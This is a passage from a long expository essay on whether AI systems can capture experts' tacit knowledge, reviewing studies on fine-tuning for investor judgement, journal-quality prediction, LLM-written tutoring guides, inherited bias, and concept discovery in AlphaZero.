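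The investors found these tasks trivial but got stuck when they tried to explain their decisions. For example, they wanted to see an article about shares falling after Donald Trump threatened China with new tariffs, but thought one about him insisting that Greenland was his was irrelevant. Both articles are about politics that could affect markets, and a simple instruction to pick out relevant articles doesn't separate them.

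The researchers first gave frontier models a prompt that only stated each task. They then asked the experts to write proper instructions. The experts also suggested changing the labels for news articles. A small company's first sale of shares to the public is clearly financial news, but it doesn't matter to an investor who follows whole economies. So they replaced "relevant" and "irrelevant" with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Finally, the researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

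| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, plain prompts | about 50% |
| Frontier models, prompts improved by experts | mid-70s |
| Best frontier model, prompts improved by experts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after basic training | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full training | 84.7% |

The fine-tuned model made about 30 percent fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Its accuracy also passed 80 percent, the level the investors said they would need before they trusted a system in their daily work. Automatic prompt optimization had not improved the frontier models any further.

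Thinking Machines presents this as evidence that fine-tuning captures judgement that experts can't write into a prompt. But written instructions closed about 25 points of the 35-point gap between the average frontier model with a plain prompt and the fine-tuned model. The investors evidently could explain much of what they did once somebody asked them to write instructions for a definite task, so that part of their knowledge was what Collins calls relational. The claim may be right about the remaining 10 points or so, though some of those may come from conventions that a more patient writer could have spelled out, such as what counts as the start of the boilerplate.

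The researchers first bought labels from outside firms whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on these labels did badly because many of them were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the outsiders' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the cases where the model's label differed from the outsiders'. This works well for finding careless mistakes, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, but less well for finding mistakes that the outsiders made consistently. If they had all marked articles like the Greenland one as relevant, the model would probably have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen those cases.

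Good labels were necessary but not enough, because the training method also mattered. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same question and training makes the more successful ones more likely. With the basic version of this method, the model scored below the best frontier model. It did better when the researchers trained it on one task at a time in rotation, changed the rule that limits how far each step can alter the model, and penalised it for moving too far from the best earlier version of itself. Leaving out any one of these changes lowered its score by at least 10 points.

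The headline figure warrants caution. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service on which the researchers trained the model. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from the companies' own evaluation and that both have an interest in selling their products. The study also doesn't report how many documents were in the tests or how often two investors agreed with each other. The model had little room left to improve if investors agreed only 85 percent of the time, but it was still missing something if they almost always agreed.

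The frontier models in the study are also out of date. The newest one named is GPT 5.4, and much stronger models have appeared since. GPT 5.4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT 5.2, but a comparison of two similar versions is weak evidence about later ones. Stronger models will probably make better use of written instructions, but they will still need instructions or examples to identify what a particular fund finds interesting. Developers can also fine-tune newer open-weight models.

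### Learning from what journals publish

Bridgewater had to pay for its labels, but many professions, including academic publishing, already have large records of past decisions. Researchers choose which ideas to pursue partly by a sense of what is promising, which they find hard to define. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tried to teach language models this sense by showing them where ideas had ended up.

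The study began with management research. Experts sorted 19 journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A language model then condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that described the question and the approach but left out the results, the authors and the journal. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 4,479 pitches, each paired with the tier of the article's journal. They tested the models on 120 other pitches, 30 from each tier, all from articles published after June 2025.

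Eleven frontier models took the same test with a prompt that explained what makes an idea novel and useful. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each, also took the test, as did 174 junior researchers.

| Who judged the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
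| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The smallest of the four fine-tuned models whose size is public, with only 4 billion parameters, got the best result. The frontier models tended to rate pitches too generously or avoid the extreme tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier.

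The method also worked in seven other social sciences. The best model for each field was right 85.5 percent of the time in psychology but only 55.0 percent in public administration. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged between 30 and 35 percent across all the fields. On the tenth of pitches where the fine-tuned models were most confident, they were right about 95 percent of the time on average. The human experts, by contrast, were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

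The comparison is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the majority vote excludes 31 pitches on which the experts tied. The experts also had a different task. They rated the quality of an idea, but the researchers counted them wrong if the rating didn't match the tier of the journal, so an editor who recognised a good idea that was published in a minor journal would have been marked wrong.

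### What the tier of a journal measures

Gong and colleagues accept that the tier is only a stand-in for quality. Journal reviewers judge a paper's data, methods and writing as well as its idea, so a good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was too small. The pitch leaves out much of what reviewers see, so neither people nor models could be expected to get every tier right, and the experts had to judge without most of the information they normally use.

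The fine-tuned models may do so much better than chance because they detect the quality of the idea in a pitch, or because they pick up on the topics, favourite theories or vocabulary of particular journals. Gong and colleagues argue against the second explanation because the same models scored close to chance before fine-tuning. This is not a strong argument, since fine-tuning could have taught them exactly those cues. In a side test, the researchers gave frontier models a prompt that named lists of journals, and the models often guessed where a pitch belonged from its topic and style. A fine-tuned model may have learned to do something similar, and more successfully.

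As a partial check, the researchers cut each pitch to 40 to 60 words. The largest fine-tuned model's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, which suggests that it did not depend much on the phrasing. But the score of GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. A stricter test would be to train a model on some journals and test it on others in the same tiers.

Another result suggests that the frontier models could judge the ideas better than their scores on the four-tier test imply. When choosing which of two pitches came from the higher tier, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 78.7 percent, and GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning 76.0 percent. The fine-tuned model's lead was much smaller than on the four-tier test. The experts also agreed more about which ideas were stronger than about which tier each belonged in. Much of what the models learned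 from fine-tuning may therefore have been where management journals draw the lines between tiers.

Knowing where researchers and editors draw those lines is still knowledge, and it is close to what Collins means by collective tacit knowledge. Gong and colleagues say that their method makes such knowledge available to computers, but it did so only for one period. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the new pitches, against 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent articles. The older model called far too many ideas exceptional because researchers and editors had since raised their standards, and it could learn the new standards only by training on their newer decisions.

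The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for reasoning in words before it chose a tier, and it reached only 40.3 percent. They suggest that this sort of judgement is easier to learn from examples than through explicit reasoning, which would fit the idea of tacit knowledge well. But Bridgewater's researchers got good results from reinforcement learning after several changes to their method, so the low score may be partly due to the training set-up.

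### Does the judgement deserve copying?

Both studies measured success by agreement with people's decisions. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own version of the report, says its larger aim is a "fully functional artificial investor". For that, the fund would want to know whether reading the articles the model picks leads to better investments, as well as whether an investor would pick the same articles.

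Gary Klein, who helped to develop the critical decision method, trusted experts' intuitions more than Daniel Kahneman did, a psychologist known for documenting errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can see are reliably connected to what happens next. The expert also needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those connections. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because people can feel just as sure of a baseless intuition.

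Two business examples show the importance of a regular environment. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, list a study in which 13 executives, managers and sales staff predicted how many pages of advertising Time magazine would sell. Their predictions correlated at 0.75 with actual sales. In another study, 38 professional analysts predicted the returns on shares and other securities, and their predictions correlated at 0.12 with the actual returns. A model could learn to imitate either group, but a copy of the analysts would be almost useless for choosing shares, even though it would be consistent and cheap to run.

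Feedback is often missing even in regular environments. Kaufmann and colleagues note that managers hear little about how accurate their judgements were, and that doctors may never learn whether a diagnosis was right because the patient doesn't come back or goes to another doctor. Feedback can also mislead. Dawes describes a waiter who decides that some customers will tip badly, gives them worse service and gets the small tip he expected. A lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the firm would have repaid it, so she can't learn much from her refusals.

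Even accurate feedback may not be enough. The experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed showed no sign that people learned more when they were told the outcome of each case, though telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help. These were mostly short laboratory tasks with about 100 cases, and professionals have years to learn, but the result is still a reason not to treat long experience as proof of skill.

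If a developer has good records of outcomes, it usually makes more sense to train a model on those than on the experts' decisions. In Goldberg's data, the best formula for predicting the diagnoses directly scored 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a psychologist. Goldberg recommended copying the judge only where nobody knows the outcomes. But those are often fields where the experts have had little feedback either, and where nobody can check how good the copy is.

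### Copying bias

Learning from decisions removes random errors, because they point in different directions and cancel out, but errors that an expert makes consistently remain. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also give that information the wrong weight. Training can reproduce a prejudice as readily as a skill, because both are regular patterns in the decisions. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may have inherited from journals a preference for work that adds a little to existing research over work that is new.

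*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes a case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member involved in admissions, began writing a program to take over the first screening of applicants. He refined it until its choices matched the human selectors' 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 it was screening all the initial applications.

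By that measure the program copied the selectors very well. It also gave lower scores to women and people whose names did not look European. Two doctors at the school eventually raised concerns, and Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. This bias was already present in the selectors' decisions.

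A human panel could have gone on this way for years, because each rejection would have had its own plausible explanation. The program applied the same penalty every time, and investigators could find it in the scores. A fine-tuned language model has no list of penalties to inspect, but its developers should submit the same application under different names and compare the results before they use the model to screen anyone.

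## Can a model put into words what the experts could not?

A fine-tuned model can copy an expert's decisions without explaining them in writing. A language model might be able to read the same decisions and write down the thinking behind them.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* directly tests whether a model can put into words what experts could not. Mina Cho and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota released the study in August 2026 and revised it in October.

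### Writing out how tutors think

The study used 700 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions with children in grades one to five of American schools. Each excerpt ends with the child making a mistake, and comes with the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert teacher later said they would have given.

In one excerpt, the tutor asks how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and the child answers ten. The novice tells the child it was a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

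GPT-4o received 320 of these excerpts, as many as it could process at once. It was told that experts have tacit knowledge, and was asked to compare the two replies and write out the decisions an expert makes before answering. A typical result had eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and end with praise.

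For comparison, Cho and colleagues used a framework that other researchers had developed from cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors. Its three steps are to infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of that strategy. Each step has a list of options, and the strategies include giving a hint, simplifying the question and encouraging the student.

GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but with a limit of three steps. In the first experiment, it used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths read one of the guides or none, and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was, and in the first experiment also for how human it sounded.

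| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guide | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o, with conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| From GPT-4o, with conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The last guide beat the interviews by 0.246 points in the first experiment and 0.517 in the second, where it brought the novices up to the experts' level. Without the conversations, GPT-4o's guide did no better than the interviews. Limiting the guide to three steps made it slightly worse in the first experiment and removed its advantage over the interviews in the second.

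### What the scores measured

GPT-4o wrote the guides and then scored the replies, so it might have favoured replies that matched its own idea of good teaching. To check, Cho and colleagues asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 of the replies without knowing where each came from. The tutors' ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. Grok 4 Fast, another company's model, also scored the replies from both experiments, with similar results. The scores for caring therefore look fairly reliable, and those for usefulness less so. Forty replies are too few to show whether the tutors would have preferred the same guide as GPT-4o.

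GPT-4o without any guide also scored about as well as the expert teachers (0.04 points lower), even though its replies sometimes just gave the child the answer. Either it was already almost as good as an expert at this task, or the scores didn't measure some of what the experts did well. No child read any of the new replies, so the study can't show which would have helped a child learn.

GPT-4o's best guide improved on the interview framework most clearly in caring. Novices who used the guide came 0.82 points closer to the experts on caring than those who used the framework, but the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The guide told novices to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which is easy to do. About 60 percent of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 percent among novices who used a guide that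 GPT-4o wrote without access to the conversations.

This is weak evidence that the model found something the experts could not say. The interview framework also mentions encouraging and motivating the student, but only as two options in long lists. The experts had already put this part of their knowledge into words, and a clearer layout might have been enough to get novices to use it.

General advice on teaching did well too. Cho and colleagues took tips on correcting students from the websites of two American colleges and gave them to GPT-4o in place of the guide. The replies scored about as well overall as those based on the tutoring conversations. They were at least as caring, but less useful by 0.40 points with one set of tips and 0.60 with the other. When GPT-4o could search a larger set of 420 conversations while writing its guide, the guide beat both sets of tips overall. These differences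 suggest that the conversations probably contributed something specific to teaching maths, and they are better evidence for the study's claim than the extra praise.

However, the conversations seem to matter less with newer models. The researchers repeated the first experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the guides, used them and scored the replies. The guides based on conversations again beat the interviews, but were not significantly better than the ones these models wrote without seeing any conversations. The newer models may have learned more from published advice about teaching. Their training data could also have included the original interview study, which came out after GPT-4o's training data ended but before theirs did. In a field where experts publish little, the records might matter more.

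Model capability also matters. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from early 2024, the interview framework beat every guide the model wrote.

The novices' training was also very short. They replied to isolated mistakes right after reading a page of steps and three worked examples. They might not remember the steps a month later, and a real tutor also has to decide what to do when the first reply doesn't work.

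### Useful guidance and true explanations

A guide is useful if people make better decisions when they follow it, but it is a true explanation only if it describes what experts notice and how they decide. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is accurate but doesn't help a cyclist. A swimming teacher might tell a child to kick as if shaking off a loose shoe, and this could work very well even though expert swimmers don't think about shoes.

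Cho and colleagues show that GPT-4o's guide was useful, at least by their scores. They also argue that the model learned the experts' decision patterns, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Guides based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, while guides based on many gave consistently better ones. Cho and colleagues argue that the number of conversations should not have mattered so much if the model had only copied the experts' style. However, a model may also need several examples to pick up a style.

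The guide gives some reason to doubt that it is a true explanation. The model was prompted for the decisions that experts make before their first reply, but some of the steps, such as acknowledging the student's progress at the end, belong later in the lesson. The expert who suggested drawing the cookies followed only a few of the eight steps. A true explanation would include the reason this child needed a picture when another might need a question, but the guide recommends much the same sequence for every mistake. The interview framework at least starts with identifying the type of error the child has made. That framework may be closer to how experts think but harder for a beginner to use.

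A better test would use the written steps to predict which strategy an expert will choose for a new mistake. Researchers could then change one detail, such as whether the child was guessing, and see whether the expert's reply changes as the steps predict. The tutoring study included neither test, so it does not show whether the guide describes the experts' thinking.

A language model's explanation of an expert's decisions could sound sensible but hide the real reasons. This may not matter much for training beginners, but it matters more if a bank wants to know why its lender refuses certain loans. Nisbett and Wilson found that people tend to explain their own decisions by citing plausible causes, and a model trained on textbooks may do the same for an expert's decisions. If someone had asked such a model to explain the admissions decisions at St George's, it might have cited grades and references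 and never mentioned sex or race.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is true by having it discover a rule they invented. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), several parties judge parts by a public rule, and each also applies private exceptions that the researchers planted in the data. A frontier model received the public rule and records of each party's decisions, then judged 347 of 360 new borderline parts correctly. The rules it wrote out gave the right answer for 96.9 percent of all possible parts.

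These results are good, but correct decisions did not guarantee a correct explanation. In two runs on identical material, the model gave the same answers on a set of test cases but wrote rules that disagreed about 450 other possible cases. At least one of the two sets of rules must have been wrong in each of those cases, and the matching test answers did not reveal the error.

Two smaller models made a more worrying mistake. When asked to write the exceptions as changes to a decision-making network, both left out the same factor. Their versions agreed with every record but made 1,575 mistakes across the full range of possible parts. As *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* points out, no check against the records could have caught this. A real expert's past cases could leave the same kind of gap, particularly for rare situations.

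Disagreements between explanations can be useful, though. If a model writes two rules that both fit a lender's records, a program can look for a hypothetical loan application that the rules would decide differently and ask the lender to decide it. Her decision eliminates at least one of the rules, and she doesn't have to explain it. This resembles the "what if" questions in the critical decision method, except that the program can choose the ones that best separate the rival rules.

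Some designs also ask experts to check the written result. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs what happened in each case before it tries to generalise. It records something as a habit only if it recurs across cases, and keeps strict prohibitions separate from preferences. If the expert mentions a similar case, the system does not treat the similarity as evidence of a cause. Practitioners who then review the model's proposals should be good at spotting advice that would fail in practice, but they may accept a wrong account of their own thinking if it sounds plausible.

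*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that uses a language model to produce clinical decision rules that people can read and audit. If such rules come from patient outcomes rather than doctors' decisions, they could lead to excellent treatment without describing how any doctor thinks.

### Passing on a skill without explaining it

Experts' skills can also help beginners without anyone writing down a rule. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American business software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. Some had access to an AI assistant that suggested replies during the chat.

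The assistant was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, an early language model. Its developers trained it on past chats labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by the best agents, hoping the model would pick up skills that are hard to specify, such as knowing when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer. Further training encouraged empathetic replies and discouraged unprofessional ones.

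The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. On average, it helped agents solve 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 percent. New agents who had used it for two months did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who had never had it.

The most skilled fifth of agents solved about as many problems per hour as before, but the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. This makes sense if the assistant mostly passed on what the best agents already did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest it may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

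The assistant also linked to the company's technical documents, so some of the gain came from finding explicit knowledge faster. Sending a ready-made reply is also quicker than typing one. But the agents seem to have learned something as well. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant still finished their chats faster than before they got it. This advantage grew the longer they had used it. It appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them. Faults were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

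The wording of the chats supports the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in meaning between the most and least skilled agents' text was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. The less skilled agents changed their writing more. They were apparently learning to write like their best colleagues, although a change in customers' questions could also have affected the comparison.

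Learning from the assistant is more like an apprenticeship than reading a manual. Managers at the company often told agents to work faster without explaining how. The assistant suggested a specific sentence when an agent needed one, and the agent could see how the customer responded. But an agent who has learned this way may not be able to explain why the sentence works, and the company still has no written account of what its best agents know.

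The method also depends on those agents continuing to produce good examples. They followed the suggestions more often over time, even though their work was slightly worse with the assistant. If they stop finding their own solutions, future versions will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no such decline, but their study was fairly short.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an AI assistant improved customer-service conversations but didn't solve more of the customers' problems. It also disrupted the work of the best agents. As in the tutoring study, the experts' manner seems to have been easier to pass on than their ability to solve the problem. The software company is a partial exception, because its less skilled agents worked faster and also solved a larger share of their customers' problems.

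### Lessons from a chess program

Researchers can inspect the numbers inside a trained model, which gives it an advantage over a human expert as a subject of study. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used the numbers inside AlphaZero to look for chess ideas that human players did not have. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. It does not produce reasons for its moves, so its skill is tacit in much the same way as an expert's.

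For each position, AlphaZero's neural network computes thousands of numbers, called activations. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. The researchers compared the activations along this continuation with those along a worse one, and looked for a pattern that was consistently stronger in the better line. They did this by solving:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

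Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the better line, and z⁻ₜ is the same list for the worse line. The pattern, v, is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives v·z, which measures how strongly the pattern is present. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimizing it sets most of the weights to zero, so the pattern uses only a few activations. For plans to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

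This produced many patterns, most of no interest. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took earlier versions of AlphaZero that usually missed the right move in positions showing a given pattern. They trained each version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the patterns. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because data from human games could describe them just as well as data from AlphaZero's own games.

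Four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each worked through a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one of them from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12.

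In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but this use of the idea surprised the grandmaster.

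Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. There was no comparison group that studied other positions. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than descriptions, so the researchers could teach the machine's skill without making it explicit. They did try to describe some of the concepts, but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete.

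The same approach might work on a model trained to copy human experts. Researchers could search a mammogram model for patterns that separate suspicious images from normal ones, then collect clear examples of each pattern for trainees to study. This would be harder than in chess, because a stronger player can supply the right answer to any chess puzzle and the chess pupils were among the world's best players.

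Such patterns may be even harder to put into words. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers, which process the position first, represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent, so human chess vocabulary describes those layers less well.

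## Why do some hold that this work will stay with people?

Software can already interview experts, copy many of their decisions and write advice that beginners can use. Some people who study expertise still expect capturing it to remain mainly human work. They argue that machines lack something the work requires, or that people should keep doing it even if machines become able to. The same person often makes both claims, but they need different kinds of evidence.

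### Knowledge that belongs to a group

Collins argues that machines can't join a community and pick up its collective tacit knowledge, which is the best-known claim about what they lack. He says people do this in stages. Small children learn to speak and to understand the moral code in the family, older ones learn more specialised skills at school, and adults learn the ways of a profession in higher education and at work. Part of what they learn is when it is legitimate to break a rule, which is hard to write into the rule itself.

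*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) applies this idea to language models, using an example from physics. For a study published in 2014, Collins sent a paper to a small group of physicists who worked on detecting gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. Their instruments, called interferometers, send laser light down long tubes with the air pumped out. The paper, by a university physics professor, radically criticized the idea that such instruments could detect the waves. One of the physicists admired its clear figures and remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but the group chose not to study it any further.

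The physicists had several reasons. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little in science. The journal and the paper kept citing the same few people. Something about the style was wrong, and the paper looked like one more attack on the theory of relativity. Physicists had long since stopped taking such attacks seriously. Collins added that the physicists' training had taught them which journals to read, so they would normally never have seen this one.

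Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements mostly by talking in small groups of trusted colleagues, and that most of this talk goes unpublished. Language models learn from text and do not take part in these conversations.

Some of the physicists' reasons are on the public record, though, so a program could look up the author's other papers and count how often the journal cites itself. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources alone, but doubt physicists would trust it. Somebody would have to decide how much self-citation is too much, and they admit that their own paper, which cites Collins a great deal, might fail the test. More importantly, a model that judged papers by how well they fit the existing literature would reject every radical idea. The physicists knew they might be ignoring "an unknown Einstein", and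 they did sometimes consider strange claims. When Joe Weber said that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, other physicists looked into it.

Collins has since tested language models on related questions, though the 2014 study did not ask one to judge the paper. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes giving several models a false report that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10, and asking them to write it up for a journal. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models noticed the error. None noticed that such a system's signal would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. Both facts are in published physics, so a lack of access to private conversations can't fully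 explain these embarrassing mistakes.

Another test in the same paper gives some support to the opposite view. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten papers from viXra, a website for unorthodox physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists then marked its answers out of 10. On questions about the fine-structure constant, a number important in atomic and quantum theory, most of its marks were 0. Without the papers, GPT-5.1 got between 6 and 10. Collins and colleagues present this as a warning about how easily somebody could manipulate a model. But it also shows that the ordinary model could distinguish mainstream from fringe physics on these questions, using only what people had written. Collins and colleagues say this is because mainstream views dominate the technical material on the internet.

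That explanation works only for settled questions. New knowledge usually starts as talk and practice. For example, early laser builders copied a short electrical lead from each other before anyone wrote about it. Collins and Thorne point out that although people can eventually write down any given piece of this knowledge, more of it appears as a science advances. The same is probably true of medicine and finance. If so, neither people nor machines will ever finish drawing out what experts know.

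### Letting a model into the room

The natural reply to Collins is to give models the missing conversations. A laboratory or a bank could supply its internal messages, recordings of meetings and records of past decisions, and let a model follow the work as it happens. Collins's own career suggests this could work. He is not a physicist, but after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers he has twice passed a test in which judges question a real member of a group and an imitator, and try to tell them apart. He learned what he needed mainly through conversation, without having to practise as a physicist.

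Collins and Thorne take this possibility seriously, and even imagine placing a model in the same community to learn as Collins did. But Collins never had the general training in physics that comes before the specialism, so he could not make all of the physicists' judgements, and they think a model would have the same gap. They also think it would be dangerous to let models learn from speech in general. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, but a model that learned from everybody's conversations would pick up conspiracy theories along with the science.

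Both reservations are about which material a model gets and in what order. Developers could train a model on general physics first and then on the conversations of one laboratory. This would be difficult and expensive, but the argument doesn't show that it would fail. Collins now concedes that future models might acquire an equivalent of a human upbringing.

Getting the recordings may be the hardest part, because experts have the same reasons to refuse them as to avoid an interviewer. Recording could also change what experts say. The physicists' conversations are useful partly because colleagues who trust each other can say that someone's results are worthless, and they might not say it if a company were storing every word.

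One part of Collins's argument would hold even if recordings were perfect. Whether something counts as fringe science or an acceptable loaf of bread depends partly on what the members of a community accept. A model might predict their verdict every time, but its own verdict would carry no weight until they chose to give it some. This point of principle concerns who is entitled to decide, not how much a machine can learn.

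Later evidence counts against Collins and Thorne's broader claim that language models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more of the answers, and that models work at the level of a PhD only in searching the literature. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the results of a test with 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem. It could search the literature, but it could not have found the problems and their solutions there.

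This result fits another part of their paper better. They expected machines to be useful in what they call "hypernormal" sciences, where everybody agrees on the methods and progress consists of solving set puzzles. In the physics test, people had chosen the puzzles and made sure that each had a definite answer. The physicists who ignored the fringe paper were making a different sort of decision, about what deserved their attention.

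### What a verdict leaves out

Records of past decisions have gaps too. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf observed managers at a large American hospital evaluating five AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores, but none performed as well as the managers had expected when the hospital tried them.

Each tool's score depended on how well its answers matched the "ground truth", which in practice meant labels supplied by qualified experts. The managers came to realise that many of these labels were uncertain. Lebovitz and her colleagues distinguish experts' know-what, such as the verdict on a scan, from their know-how, which is how they reach a verdict when the evidence is unclear. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow might look at an older scan, check the patient's history or ask a colleague. The tools had learned only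 from the verdicts, and testing them against more verdicts of the same kind could not reveal the problem.

Developers can fix some of this by giving a model the older scans and the patient's history, and by using biopsy results as labels where they exist. They can also record how experts work, for example by having them think aloud. But an expert may still use information that never reaches the computer, such as how a patient answers a question. Knowing how often this happens would help before deciding whether a model can take over.

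Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this. It requires the recorded facts of each case, the expert's prediction and the outcome, but not the expert's reasons:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are the same, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then count the mistakes again.
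4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones.

A doctor might see two patients with identical records, admit the one who turns out to need treatment, and send home the one who turns out to be fine. Swapping the decisions would make both wrong. If the doctor knew only what was in the records, there would be no basis for choosing between the patients, so over many such pairs, swapping should help about as often as it hurts. If swapping nearly always hurts, the doctor knew something that the records don't contain.

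Suppose that researchers shuffle the predictions 999 times, and 12 of the shuffled sets do at least as well as the doctor. They count the doctor's real predictions as one more set, which makes 13 out of 1,000:

p = (12 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.013

If the doctor had no extra information, the chance of a result this good would be about 1.3 percent. Researchers commonly treat anything below 5 percent as evidence that the result was not luck.

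In the lens model, C includes both skill at combining the recorded facts in a complicated way and knowledge of something that isn't recorded. The test detects only the unrecorded knowledge, because no formula, however complicated, can distinguish two cases with identical records.

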